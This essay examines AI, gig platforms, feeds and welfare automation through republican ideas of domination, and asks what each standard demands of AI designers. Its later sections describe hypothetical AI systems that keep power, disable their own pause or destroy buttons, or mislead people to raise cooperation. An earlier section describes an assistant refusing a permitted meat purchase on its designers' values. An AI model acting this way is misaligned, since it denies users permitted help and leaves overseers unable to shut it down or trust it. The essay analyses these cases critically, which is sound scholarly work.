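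Sparks and Jayaram suggest that a person judged by a human official can judge the official in return. She can blame or resent a judge, for example, and he can feel it. She can criticise a machine, but resenting it makes no sense. She might blame its designer, but the designer is further from the decision and may honestly say that nobody could have foreseen it. They compare this with a caste system, in which the lower castes may not reproach the upper ones. They aren't sure how much the difference matters, and allow that being able to criticise may be enough.

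Blame offers limited protection. Martin Delany could blame Harvard's medical faculty, but that didn't get him back into the school. Few drivers seem troubled that their blame has no effect on a traffic camera. The missing relationship may matter mainly when the stakes are as high as prison.

Another problem is that the case for automation depends on machines that apply rules without discretion, as a traffic camera does. But "reasonable suspicion" is as vague for a machine as for a police officer. Either someone turns it into a fixed test beforehand, using their discretion once for everybody, or the machine has to judge each case. A machine that could judge such cases well would be much closer to Pettit's plan-making agent, so automation would not have removed the discretion. Sparks and Jayaram set aside advanced AI with something like a will as remote from their concerns, but it is less remote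 now that AI agents plan and carry out long tasks.

A fixed test also lets the person who writes it influence more decisions than any officer could. Lazar points out that the only way to influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions used to be through the proper legislative and judicial processes. Now the head of a company that sells a widely used risk score can do it by choosing one definition of fairness over another.

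### The assistant that won't buy meat

The people who choose an AI model's values have similarly wide influence. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, separate the technical problem of getting a model to follow certain values from the normative problem of choosing them. Experts could choose the values, or the choice could be democratic, with everyone affected having a say. Some supporters of the democratic approach argue that any other approach imposes values on people, or even dominates them.

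Steingrüber and Baum discuss an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat because its values forbid it. The assistant doesn't claim the kind of authority over the user that a teacher claims over a pupil. If its refusal coerces anyone, they say, the coercer is whoever set the values, and the AI is the means. That coercion would be indirect, but an abusive partner also coerces indirectly when he limits what someone can do with her bank account.

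Whether the refusal coerces her depends on her alternatives. If she can easily use another assistant or go to the shop, it coerces her no more than a vegan supermarket does. If that assistant is the standard way of shopping and is very hard to avoid, the refusal may coerce her. In the imagined city, where one AI must approve every purchase, its refusal to buy meat would amount to a ban.

Democratic alignment isn't an easy solution even then. Its supporters would have to show that the coercion would otherwise be unjustified, that a democratic procedure could justify it, and that experts couldn't avoid it some other way. Any procedure assumes values that some people reject, such as equal votes. What everyone can agree on may be too little to regulate an AI, and adding anything more would again impose values on people who reject them.

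Experts could instead appeal to a rule for acting under moral uncertainty, such as "maximise expected choiceworthiness", which weights the value that each moral view gives an action by the probability that the view is right. Suppose the designers are 80% sure that helping someone buy meat is fine, with a value of 1, but think there is a 20% chance that it is a grave wrong, with a value of −10. Refusing has a value of 0. Helping then scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−10) = −1.2, so the assistant refuses. It may be reasonable for the designers to run their own lives this way, but the user loses the assistant's help because of a view that even the designers think is probably false, and she had no say in the numbers.

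Steingrüber and Baum favour combining expert judgement with public participation, and they want safeguards against AI monopolies and against models that all have the same values. Republicans have their own reason to support these safeguards. If several independent assistants are on the market, no single company can stop the user from buying meat, and the companies can't do it together unless each can count on the others to adopt the same rule. But if one company can buy up the rest, having many brands to choose from protects her much less than it seems to.

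### Good rules from the wrong people

Lazar's objection applies even when the values are good. He uses "automatic authorities" to mean automated systems that people use to exercise power over others by shaping what those others may know, what they may have and what their options are. He says that a developer who trains a chatbot to refuse certain requests is partly aligning the model with human values, but is also "using the model to govern users".

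In his view, some people's power over others always needs to be justified, because it threatens individual freedom, social equality and a community's ability to govern itself. Good results can outweigh that threat but can't remove it. To remove it, the power-holder must also follow fair procedures, including ways to contest decisions, and have proper authority, meaning they are the right person or body to decide.

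Lazar's main example is contact-tracing apps during the Covid-19 pandemic, which could work well on most phones only through a Bluetooth protocol that Apple and Google had developed. The companies chose a decentralised design, which protected privacy but couldn't support the tracing that health workers did by hand. He says that the choice belonged to the public health authorities of democratic countries, though he doesn't say that the companies struck the wrong balance.

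There are good reasons to think the companies' decision was better than the alternatives. Somebody had to design the protocol, and some governments might have misused a central register of everyone's contacts. But these reasons don't show that the companies had the authority to make the decision, and a different pair of executives could have decided the other way just as freely.

Proper authority seems less important in small matters. Lazar mentions that Meta put a four-foot boundary around each user's avatar in its virtual world to stop users from groping or crowding each other. AI safety researchers admire this kind of boundary, and few people would want a public vote on it. This fits Lazar's view that the larger an institution's place in people's lives, the more it needs authority from them. A rule for a virtual world that people can leave needs much less of that authority than a rule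 for a city's only payment system.

If the city's AI holds power in its own right, it needs authority too. The residents might have given it some by voting to install it. But if they later voted to remove it and couldn't, it would still control the doors without anyone's authorisation.

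## Algorithmic domination at work, on platforms and in public services

Companies and governments already use software to decide who gets work, what people read and who owes money to the state. Researchers who call this algorithmic domination often point to harm, such as falling pay or false debts. But harm alone doesn't establish domination in the republican sense, which depends on who holds the power, which choices it covers and what people can do about it.

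### An evening on the app

Muldoon and Raekstad's *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy* (2022) is about ride-hail drivers and food couriers, whom companies often treat as independent contractors. They define people as subject to algorithmic domination if someone has a dominating power over them and an algorithm directly determines at least part of how that power operates, by sending instructions that no human has to interpret first. They hold that the dominators are the company's owners and managers, who act as a group through the software.

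Nineteenth-century labor republicans objected that workers had to accept some boss, and that the boss could dictate the contract and control the work itself. Muldoon and Raekstad think app companies have given bosses new tools for running the working day by controlling information, tasks, and rewards and punishments.

A platform company's software picks a driver for each trip, sets the fee and may set the route and the time allowed. It shows the driver only what the company wants them to know about the trip. If the driver turns down too many trips, the software can lower their ranking or withhold a bonus, and a low enough score can lead to "deactivation", the industry's term for closing a worker's account. None of this requires advanced AI. Wu (2026), in *The New Architecture of Control*, describes systems that assign tasks, rank workers and trigger deactivation with fairly simple if-then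 rules.

Muldoon and Raekstad count even a small penalty for declining a trip as an exercise of domination. Bonuses are harder to classify. Uber's "Quest" scheme pays drivers extra for completing consecutive rides, and DoorDash rewards couriers for accepting orders back to back. Tech Policy Press' *Why Gig Platform Wage Theft Is a Governance Crisis* calls such schemes psychologically coercive. On Pettit's account, a bonus interferes with drivers only if they can't afford to turn it down. If fares are so low that a driver needs the bonus to pay for the car, losing it acts as a penalty for refusing a trip.

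The companies say that drivers are freer than employees because they can log off whenever they like. Muldoon and Raekstad accept that workers enjoy this flexibility, and it limits the company's power, since no manager can order a driver to start work. But it gives drivers no say over fees, and someone with rent to pay can't log off for long. Moving to a rival app helps only if the rival offers better terms.

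Muldoon and Raekstad don't blame the technology itself. They suggest that a platform co-operative could use algorithms without dominating anyone. If the drivers owned the company, they could decide together how the software should share out trips. A driver who lost the vote might dislike the result, but would have had the same influence over it as everyone else.

### What the pay records show

Drivers can rarely see enough of a pay system to judge it. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) overcame this problem in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* by using data protection law, which entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. With Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that supports gig workers, they collected the records of 258 Uber drivers in the UK, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

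Uber at first kept a fixed 20% of each fare, and later 25%. In early 2023 it introduced "dynamic pricing" in London, which varies the passenger's price and the driver's fee separately, depending on place, time, the chance of a cancellation and other factors that Uber doesn't disclose. In the following year, Uber's median cut rose, and on some trips it reached 50%.

Uber drivers' gross hourly pay fell from £22.20 to £19.06, about 14%, according to Workplace Journal's *Uber drivers face more unpaid hours under dynamic pay system, study reveals* (2025). The University of Oxford says these figures are adjusted for inflation but don't deduct drivers' operating costs. Most drivers earned less per hour than before, though a few earned more. Passengers paid more, and drivers spent more time waiting for trips.

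Uber and the UK's Supreme Court disagree about whether waiting for a passenger counts as work. In 2021 the court upheld a ruling that drivers are working whenever they are logged in and available. Uber still pays them only for driving to a passenger and for the trip itself. A driver who makes £120 from six hours of trips and waits another four hours has earned £20 an hour by Uber's definition and £12 by the court's.

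The drivers in the study volunteered through an organisation that campaigns for them, so they may not be typical. Binns and colleagues also compared pay before and after the change without a comparison group that stayed on the old system, so other changes in the trade may explain part of the fall. TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025) reports that Uber rejects the findings. When earlier media reports put Uber's cut as high as 47%, a spokesman said that this wasn't true over a whole week and that the rate had been stable for years. But an average can hide large differences between trips. If Uber takes 50% of one £10 fare, 10% of another and 20% of two more, it has taken 25% on average. Since December 2024, Uber has shown drivers a weekly average but not its cut of each trip.

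Falling pay is evidence of harm. If pay had risen to £25 an hour under the same system, drivers would have been richer but no better able to check or change what Uber paid them. Muldoon and Raekstad argue more generally that higher wages don't necessarily end domination. The study gives better evidence of power when it reports that drivers can't see what a passenger is paying and that Uber forbids them to ask. The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, says that workers can't "see, influence or meaningfully challenge" the processes that set their incomes.

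Drivers didn't control the old system either, since Uber could raise its cut from 20% to 25%. But they knew the rule and could tell when Uber had broken it. On Lovett's early view, the known rule gave them some protection from domination, which dynamic pricing removed. On Pettit's stricter view, Uber had uncontrolled power over pay all along and has now made that power harder to see.

### Losing the account

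Human Rights Watch's 2025 survey of 127 platform workers in Texas found median earnings after expenses of $5.12 an hour including tips, well below the federal minimum wage of $7.25. A survey of that size in one state can't show what gig workers earn nationally.

The organisation's findings on surveillance are more relevant to power. According to Tech Policy Press, platforms track workers' location, speed, braking and phone use, often even when they are off duty. They use the data to score behaviour, and the scores affect wages, the number of offers and whether a worker stays on the platform. A worker can lose an account instantly, with no human review and little recourse. Even if a company deactivates few people, drivers who know they could lose their accounts this way have good reason to hesitate before refusing a trip. Some workers trick the software, but they risk deactivation by doing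 so.

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, creates some external checks. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work, the law must presume that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Platforms must tell workers which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them. They may not process data about workers' emotional states or private conversations. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account. The worker can demand written reasons and a review, and the platform must answer a request for review within two weeks.

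Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. If a government is late, drivers generally can't enforce the new rights against a private company, because a directive binds governments rather than companies. The directive doesn't cover the British drivers whose records Binns and colleagues studied.

Putting a human in charge of deactivation won't help much if that person approves whatever the software recommends, and even a careful manager still has power over the worker. The right to reasons and a review is more valuable, provided workers can go to court over a bad answer. The directive lets workers learn which factors affect their pay but gives them no vote on those factors. The presumption of employment may do more for their pay, because employees can usually claim a minimum wage and bargain as a group.

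### The owner of the town square

Elon Musk bought Twitter, now called X, in October 2022. *A Republican Perspective on Digital Domination* (Hoeksema, 2025) uses the purchase to show how much power over other people comes with owning a platform. Musk fired the board, cut about half the staff, restored accounts that Twitter had banned for breaking its rules, and briefly banned several journalists. That December he ran a poll on whether he should step down as head of the company, and promised to obey the result. More than 17 million people voted, and 57.5% said yes. He stepped down as chief executive the following May but still owned the company.

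In republican terms, Musk consulted users, which looks a little like popular control. But he chose the question and decided to honour the answer, and users had no way of making him do either.

Hoeksema thinks a better owner would not solve the problem, because much of a platform's power comes from the structures around it. People join a network because others are already there, so anyone who leaves on their own loses touch with those who stay. Businesses and public bodies then come to rely on the platform too. Hoeksema also draws on the political theorist Michael Thompson's idea of "constitutive domination", in which a powerful group shapes a society's norms in its own interest until people accept its power as normal. Someone who clicks "accept" on every privacy notice, for example, consents mostly out of habit. Hoeksema therefore doubts that rights to consent or to leave are enough, and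 explores forms of shared ownership such as a digital commons.

The argument about leaving is convincing, since a journalist whose readers are all on X can't take them to another network. Constitutive domination is harder to identify. Schools, churches and newspapers also shape people's norms, and this is domination only if some group controls the process and the others can't challenge it. That is easier to show for a network with one owner than for digital culture in general.

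Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, calls social media, search engines, online marketplaces and similar systems "algorithmic intermediaries". They connect people, as a telephone line does, but their owners can also use them to monitor and reshape the dealings between those people as they happen. Uber's app, for example, changes what a passenger pays and what the driver receives, and neither can see the other's side of the bargain.

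Lazar's "Algorithmic City" is the network of social relations that run through such systems. Unlike the imagined city with one AI, it has many gatekeepers. Lazar doesn't think their power should simply be abolished, which seems right because a search engine has to rank its results somehow. But users can reasonably ask who chose the ranking and whether anyone else can change it.

### Feeds and advertisements

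Much of the evidence against news feeds concerns their effect on people's opinions. *Flood the Zone with Shit* (2025) describes how Facebook gave its new emoji reactions, including "angry", up to five times the weight of a "like" in ranking posts. Facebook's own research found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. At X, Musk reportedly told engineers to put his own posts near the top of his followers' feeds. The paper argues that such manipulation dominates users because it interferes with their choices without their knowledge or control.

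It is less clear how much feeds change people's minds. One study the paper cites linked heavier Facebook use to more varied and more partisan news sources. Other researchers, including Axel Bruns, call the threat of echo chambers a myth that distracts from older political divisions.

Hamilton argues that even if feeds radicalise nobody, the companies have power over users because they could change what users see tomorrow, and users couldn't hold them to account. He cites an experiment published in 2014, in which Facebook showed some people fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones. The first group's own posts then became gloomier, and the second group's became more cheerful. The effects were tiny, so the experiment is weak evidence of harm, but Facebook's ability to run it on almost 690,000 people without asking any of them is strong evidence of its power.

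Hamilton agrees that newspapers and television can also shape what people think, and says that republicans could criticise them too. He gives two answers to the objection that users can just leave. The first is that avoiding data collection by companies such as Google would mean giving up most of the internet, including for work. The second is that people who leave social media still have to live under politicians whom its users elected. The first answer is better, because the second would apply to anything that influences voters, including a persuasive neighbour.

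Hamilton extends the idea of domination a long way in an example from advertising. A man shopping online for an engagement ring uses a private browser window so that targeted advertisements don't give away the surprise. Hamilton compares him to a slave who flatters his master to avoid punishment. But probably nobody at the advertising company knows about the proposal, and on Pettit's account a dominator has to know about their power. The man can also protect himself with a free browser setting. By contrast, a property website that could hide homes from people of one race would have power over a basic liberty, and its victims might never learn about the homes they had missed.

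Some users can already turn the ranking off. X offers a feed in order of posting, though the company could withdraw it. Facebook tested a similar feed in 2014 and found that people spent less time on the site, which gives it a commercial reason not to make the option prominent. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, so their users in the EU no longer depend on the owner's goodwill for that option. Users still can't control how far their own posts travel in other people's feeds.

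### Debts from an average

Maas thinks the debate about platforms overlooks systems that seem less harmful, such as those that help to allocate healthcare or social benefits. People need these services to exercise their basic liberties. A patient who doesn't get treatment, for example, may be too ill to find a job. Since everyone needs the basic liberties, and these services increasingly depend on AI that nobody can hold to account, Maas concludes that all citizens of digital societies are dominated.

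Explaining how the systems work would not be enough. Maas imagines a dictator who tells his subjects exactly when, how and why he will interfere with them. They know more, but he still doesn't have to serve their interests. Inviting citizens to help design a system doesn't give them control if its developers can ignore them. Maas therefore wants laws that give public participation "teeth", so that citizens can force developers to take their views into account.

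Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows that even a simple system can do harm. The government divided a person's yearly income from tax records by the 26 fortnights in a year and compared the average with what the person had reported while on benefits. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and was then unemployed for six months averaged A$1,000 a fortnight. She therefore seemed to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, although she had truthfully reported earning nothing. She then had to disprove the debt, perhaps with payslips that were several years old.

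A Federal Court judge who approved a settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of that.

These numbers measure the harm, but the government's power extended to more people than it harmed. Someone who earned the same amount every fortnight incurred no false debt, because the average was correct, but had no more control over the method than anyone else.

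From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled in individual cases that an average couldn't prove a debt. An appeal could therefore cancel one person's debt, but the government didn't challenge the rulings in court and kept using the method on everyone else. It did so for more than two years, until it conceded a case in the Federal Court in late 2019.

Robodebt supports Maas's point about explanations, because the calculation was easy to understand. It doesn't show that all citizens are dominated, because the courts did have power over the government, although people waited far too long for them to use it. If a patient can quickly get a second decision from a doctor who is free to overrule the software, the software's power over that patient is small. Judging whether people are dominated requires finding out, for each service, who can overturn a decision, how fast, and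 whether the rule changes afterwards.

### An adviser that knows its user

An AI that gives personal advice controls no locks or benefits, so any power it has over its user must work through what the user believes. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) proposes advisers that help people live by their own values instead of a fixed creed. The adviser would build one model of the user as they are and another of the person they would like to be. If a user asked whether to eat a meat dish offered by a generous host, it would look for the answer most likely to bring the two closer together.

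People's ideals change, so the adviser has to decide whether to follow each change or hold users to the values they started with. Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem. His solution is "co-reasoning", in which the adviser points out conflicts between what users say and what they do, and users help work out what they really value. He expects this to protect their values from being hijacked.

The philosopher Matthieu Queloz doubts that it would. In *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), he draws on Judith Shklar's "liberalism of fear", which puts preventing the worst abuses of power ahead of pursuing the greatest good. Companies or governments might use a trusted adviser to manipulate people. A user would struggle to argue back, because the adviser could reply that the user had felt differently on 132 earlier occasions, and few people could check that from memory. Queloz also worries that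 an adviser might treat injustices as personal problems, for example by helping an underpaid driver with budgeting without ever mentioning a union.

Lang (2025) replies in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* that a properly built adviser would take in information only from its user. Outsiders could then influence the user only through the basic assumptions that any adviser needs, such as those about logic and evidence. He accepts that the adviser would be hard to argue with but thinks that overwhelming evidence should be hard to resist. If thirty close friends and relatives all remembered the same pattern, the user ought to take them seriously too. On politics, he says that an adviser would discuss injustice with users who cared about it.

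Lang's answer describes an adviser that works as intended. He calls making companies comply "a separate matter", and admits that it would be hard to verify that an adviser wasn't secretly serving someone else's values. For a republican, this is the main issue. If the company can update the adviser, it can open another channel whenever it likes, and the user is relying on its goodwill. Thirty friends are also safer than one adviser because they have separate memories and interests, so a company that wanted to mislead the user would have to win over many of them instead of altering a single adviser.

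*AI Companion Piece*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes results from the researcher Kobi Hackenburg, who found that tailoring messages to individuals made AI systems less than one percentage point more persuasive. Additional training after the initial stage added 3.5 points, and messages containing more information were also more persuasive. This suggests that personalisation isn't the main danger, at least in attempts to change someone's opinion. But the results don't show how much influence an adviser would have after years of daily use, or who would control it. A company with that control could use it to persuade people in other ways.

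Queloz proposes three constraints: preventing domination should come first, the public should be able to contest the norms an adviser works by, and advisers should recognise civic burdens that personalisation can't remove. Lang accepts the first and supports the second, though he is unsure how far democratic control should go. He rejects the third, because an adviser that pressed political duties on a user who didn't share them would no longer be personalised. Both have a point, since a civic duty may be real, but a company that made every adviser promote it would still be steering its users.

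### If everyone is dominated

The debate about domination began with slavery, but its victims are now said to include ride-hail drivers, people on benefits, social media users and a man buying a ring. A critic can fairly object that if the word covers both a master's power to whip a slave and a company's power to choose advertisements, calling something domination no longer indicates how much it matters.

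A republican can answer that a wrong can be both common and serious. Most women in the nineteenth century lived under the legal power of a father or husband, and the fact that this power was common did not make it harmless. Many minor powers can also combine to leave someone seriously dependent, which John Danaher calls "micro-domination". A person who relied on one company's software for directions, groceries, news and advice might be able to refuse any single suggestion but find it hard to live without the company's approval.

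That answer works only if republicans also say how much power there is in each case. The cases differ greatly in what is at stake and in what people can do.

| Power | Who holds it | Choices it covers | What people can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting pay and closing accounts | The platform's owners and managers | Whether and on what terms a driver can earn a living | Log off, request their data, go to court; in the EU, demand reasons and a review where national law provides for it |
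| Ranking a feed | The platform's owner | What users see and whom they reach | Use an unranked feed where there is one, or leave and lose their audience |
| Targeting advertisements | Advertisers and advertising companies | Which offers people see | Block tracking or ignore the advertisement, if they know what they are missing |
| Claiming debts by averaging | The Australian government | How people on low incomes spend their money | Appeal individually; the method itself lasted until late 2019 |
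| Updating a personal adviser | The company that maintains it | Any decision on which the user seeks advice | Stop using it or ask someone else |

Robodebt was the clearest case of domination while it lasted, because people couldn't leave the benefits system without losing money they needed, and winning an appeal didn't stop the government from using the method on others. A driver who depends on one app for a living is in a similar position, although drivers with savings or a second job are much less exposed. A small publisher that gets nearly all its readers through one platform can't ignore that platform's feed, although most users can. The ring buyer's case hardly counts as domination.

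Pettit's theory supports this ranking, since he is mainly concerned with power over the basic liberties and treats domination as a matter of degree. The critic is right about broad claims such as Maas's, who holds that everyone in a digital society is dominated without specifying the degree. But the worry is no reason to deny that a driver is dominated when the driver's income depends on a company that can cut the fee or close the account, and that doesn't have to listen to the driver's objections.

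## What each standard asks of an AI's designers

Under non-interference, designers must limit what an AI does, but they can let it build up any amount of power that it is very unlikely to use. Non-domination requires them to limit what the AI could do unchecked, though it permits interference that people control. For example, a ride-hail company could stop interfering with its drivers by keeping all its powers and using them less. To stop dominating them, it would have to let someone else check those powers.

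| Design question | Non-interference | Non-domination |
|---|---|---|
| The AI has access it doesn't need | Acceptable if misuse is very unlikely | Remove the access, or let others block its use |
| People have asked the AI to restrict them | A loss to weigh against the benefits | Acceptable as long as they can cancel the arrangement |
| An update makes the AI gentler | An improvement | No improvement unless people also gain control |
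| Testers want evidence before release | See how the AI behaves when it can do as it likes | Have a copy try to shut people out, and see whether anyone can stop it |

Ruling out a risk as small as Ben's by watching how an AI behaves took about 30,000 trials, whereas a few attempts by a hostile copy may be enough to expose a missing safeguard. Those attempts can't prove that the safeguards would hold against a cleverer model, so testers would have to repeat them for each new version.

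### Four ways to spend an evening

Suppose Dana can spend an evening visiting her sister, seeing a doctor, going to a political meeting or staying at home. An AI runs the trams and could block the three trips by refusing her a ride. It has always let her ride, and its designers estimate a 1% chance that it will block all three trips on a given evening.

Her options can be counted in three ways. All four are open given what the AI actually does. The average number open, weighted by the probability of each choice the AI might make, is 0.99 × 4 + 0.01 × 1 = 3.97. Only one option, staying at home, remains open whatever the AI chooses. Changing the design affects the three counts differently.

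| Design | Open given what the AI does | Average over what it is likely to do | Open whatever it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original AI | 4 | 3.97 | 1 |
| A gentler AI, with a 0.01% chance of blocking her | 4 | 3.9997 | 1 |
| The original AI, but staff can overrule two of the three refusals | 4 | 3.99 | 3 |
| An AI that always blocks the meeting and can't block anything else | 3 | 3 | 3 |

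Only the last column measures non-domination, because the other two depend on the AI's goals. Making the AI gentler raises the average slightly but leaves Dana just as dependent on it. Giving the staff a way to overrule the AI raises the guaranteed number from one to three.

Even the last column needs correcting. It ranks an AI that always blocks political meetings above the original AI, though going to a meeting is a basic liberty and may matter more to Dana than the other trips. It should also leave out restrictions that Dana has asked for and can cancel.

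A bigger problem is that any capable system may score badly on this count. "Whatever it chooses" covers every action open to the AI, however unlikely. An AI that can send messages could falsely tell Dana that the clinic has closed, and one that can write software could break into the tram company's computers. As an AI becomes more capable, the guaranteed number tends towards zero, unless checks on the AI improve as quickly. If a hospital's AI and a tyrant's both score zero, the measure does little to help a designer tell them apart.

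One answer is to compare the guaranteed number with what it would be without the AI. If Dana could only stay at home before the AI's trams arrived, the number is still one, so she has lost nothing she could count on. If she used to make the same trips in her own car, but the city then banned cars, the number has fallen from four to one. Designers could aim never to reduce the guaranteed number, which would often mean keeping older ways of doing things available. But the comparison becomes less reassuring over time, because once Dana has taken a job across the city, losing the trams would leave her worse off than if they had never existed.

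### What the existing measures count

AI researchers have several measures of power, most of which they designed without the republican tradition in mind. The computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced "empowerment" in 2005. It measures how much a person's actions can affect later states of the world. If four actions lead to four different results, the person has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. That falls to zero if an AI makes all four actions lead to the same result.

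Developers can train an AI to increase this quantity without finding out what anyone wants. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes assistants trained this way, which were meant to step aside when a person has an important decision to make. These assistants raised a simulated programmer's success rate on hard coding questions by an average of 192% over a baseline.

Giving one person more influence can reduce another's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated a small grid with walls and movable boxes, where an assistant helped a user while a bystander pursued their own goals. When they trained the assistant to maximise the user's empowerment, the bystander had less empowerment than with a randomly acting assistant in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. In one layout, the bystander started trapped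 in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because moving it never helped the user.

In some of the simulations, the assistant could also freeze the bystander for three steps. With this ability, the assistant disempowered the bystander in 27% of layouts when it maximised the user's empowerment, and in 96% when it tried to infer and pursue the user's goal. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise to remove. This large difference reflects how the two assistants used their ability to freeze the bystander, but a republican would say that both dominated the bystander because both could use it whenever they liked.

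Empowerment also doesn't depend on which results matter to people. Someone who can choose among 1,000 wallpapers has about 10 bits of empowerment, while someone whose only choice is whether to leave the city has 1 bit.

An earlier measure concerns the AI's own power. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define POWER roughly as how well an agent could do on average across many possible goals if it acted optimally. Suppose an agent can choose among several final states, each with a random value between 0 and 1. The expected value of the best of *n* such states is *n*/(*n* + 1), so the agent's POWER is 1/2 with one state and 4/5 with four. Turner and colleagues proved that in many environments, most goals make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open, for example by avoiding shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers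 Tend To Seek Power*, later pointed out that trained agents needn't be even approximately optimal.

POWER partly fits the republican view because it measures what an agent could do, whatever its goals. But it doesn't distinguish power over people from power over an empty warehouse. The paper also uses "non-domination", but in an unrelated sense, for a course of action that is strictly best for at least one goal. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) also measures an AI's influence, but from the agent's actual behaviour, so an AI that could lock every door but never touched the locks would show no influence over the doors.

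In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) define domination within a formal model based on the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who judge people's freedom by what they are really able to do and be. A dominating agent has enough power over a person's information or circumstances to get the person to do what the agent wants, whatever the person values. This definition describes a capacity, as Pettit's does. But London and Heidari also describe the dominator as using this power for its own ends, which a kindly master might never do.

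Their two tests for permissible treatment also concern people's options. An interaction must leave a person at least one way of living above a basic minimum. For each of the best lives open to the person before, it must also leave one at least as good by the person's own values. An AI that gained control of every lock in a city without using any of them would seem to pass both tests, even though it could meet the definition of domination.

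### An AI that tries to give people power

The most ambitious proposal would make human power the AI's goal. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure a person's power roughly by how many goals the person could reach. They take the probability of reaching each goal, raise it to a power greater than one so that reliable options count for more, add up the results and take the logarithm. With squared probabilities, and leaving aside delays and human error, Dana has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power if all her trips are certain. The 1% risk of being blocked reduces this only to log₂(1 + 3 × 0.99²), or about 1.98 bits. If the score counted only the trips she could make whatever the AI chose, she would have log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

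Heitzig and Potham's 2025 model uses worst-case reasoning to represent people's expectations. The AI assumes that people expect the worst from any action it hasn't ruled out. People facing two unlabelled buttons would therefore press one at random, so the AI can give them more power by committing itself to what each button will do. Republicans could welcome such commitments, provided that the AI can't break them. But the AI uses its own expected behaviour when it scores people's power. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) also calculates human power from the AI's actual policy.

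The proposal has other features a republican might like. The AI gives extra weight to people with little power, and on one setting, no gain to one other person can outweigh taking away someone's last choice between two options. In all five training runs of a simulation, a robot that didn't know where a person wanted to go fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved aside to let the person pass. If the door then stays open whatever the robot does, the person no longer depends on the robot for that choice.

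But an AI with this goal might keep a lot of power for itself. Heitzig and Potham imagine a robot that opens boxes of switches that each control part of the world. People can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches. The robot hands those over and keeps the rest, because handing over switches that people can't use would delay opening the next box. If people could read four of the ten labels in each box, they would have 40 switches after ten boxes and the robot would have 60, even though their score would have risen with every box. Heitzig and Potham think it is debatable whether this is a problem if people keep gaining power. Pettit's answer would depend on whether the robot's switches affected people's basic liberties and whether anyone could stop the robot from using them.

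The robot may also control its own off switch. Heitzig and Potham describe a robot that can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. It usually enables only the pause button, because destroying it would permanently end its help. In one calculation, a person can reach the equivalent of 100 goals with the robot's help, and she has a 1% chance of pressing each button whenever it is enabled. The robot never enables both. If the chance of her destroying it falls to 0.1%, it enables both only if she could reach about 92 goals without it. So she can destroy the robot only if she hardly needs it and is very unlikely to destroy it. If the robot calculates that its help is valuable enough, it may disable the pause button too.

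An AI like this could also fail the standard of non-interference. Heitzig and Potham note that it might give people false beliefs about one another if that made them cooperate and so increased their total power. Misrepresenting someone's options counts as interference, even if everyone benefits.

An AI can sometimes maximise human power without having the power to dominate people, as the robot that unlocks the door shows. But an AI that judges people better off with its help has a reason to stop them from getting rid of it, and one that is supposed to protect the weak has a reason to keep enough power to restrain the strong. To avoid domination, a designer would therefore have to put the off switch outside the AI's control, not just hope the AI leaves it enabled.

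As Heitzig and Potham suggest, designers could reduce people's dependence on the AI by making it plan as if it had a small chance of turning into an agent that minimises human power. It would then have a reason to leave people with options that a hostile version of itself couldn't block. The larger that assumed chance, the closer the AI's goal would come to the guaranteed count in Dana's example. At 100%, though, the AI would ignore the good it might do while it remained friendly, which is too much to give up.

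### The emergency brake

London and Heidari allow an AI to override a person's choice only under strict conditions. They describe a passenger so absorbed in a conversation that he boards the wrong train, and a friend who pulls him off it. The friend knows what the passenger would choose if he were paying attention, the passenger is unaware of his mistake, there is no time to explain, and being pulled off is less of a burden than travelling in the wrong direction. A car that brakes when its distracted driver is about to hit a van can meet the same conditions.

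The brake takes an option away from the driver for a few seconds but may save her from losing many more. The standard of non-interference therefore supports the brake if it works well and rarely stops the car by mistake.

Republicans would also ask who else can use the brake. If the manufacturer can stop any car remotely, every driver travels by the manufacturer's permission, even if it has never sent the command. Designers could avoid this by letting only the car's own sensors trigger the brake and by preventing outsiders from changing the car's software without the owner's consent. Letting the driver switch the brake off would give her more control but put pedestrians at risk. A law requiring the brake to stay on could still leave her free, if citizens controlled the law and it gave nobody the power to stop her car at will.

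### The spending lock

London and Heidari describe someone who fears being scammed and installs an AI that blocks gift card purchases after a suspicious message. An AI with a simple rule against blocking payments would have to refuse to help. A supporter of non-interference could allow the lock because it saves money, but would still count each blocked purchase as a loss of freedom. For a republican, the lock is like the friend with the key to the alcohol cabinet, and the user stays free as long as she controls the lock.

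Deciding how she should be able to cancel the lock is harder. If it opens as soon as she asks, a scammer will tell her to ask. Heitzig and Potham's AI protects people from mistakes by asking them to confirm some orders. If a person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, asking for one confirmation raises the chance that the AI eventually does what that person wants from 90% to about 99%. Confirmation catches random slips, but it doesn't help someone who sincerely believes that her grandson needs the money.

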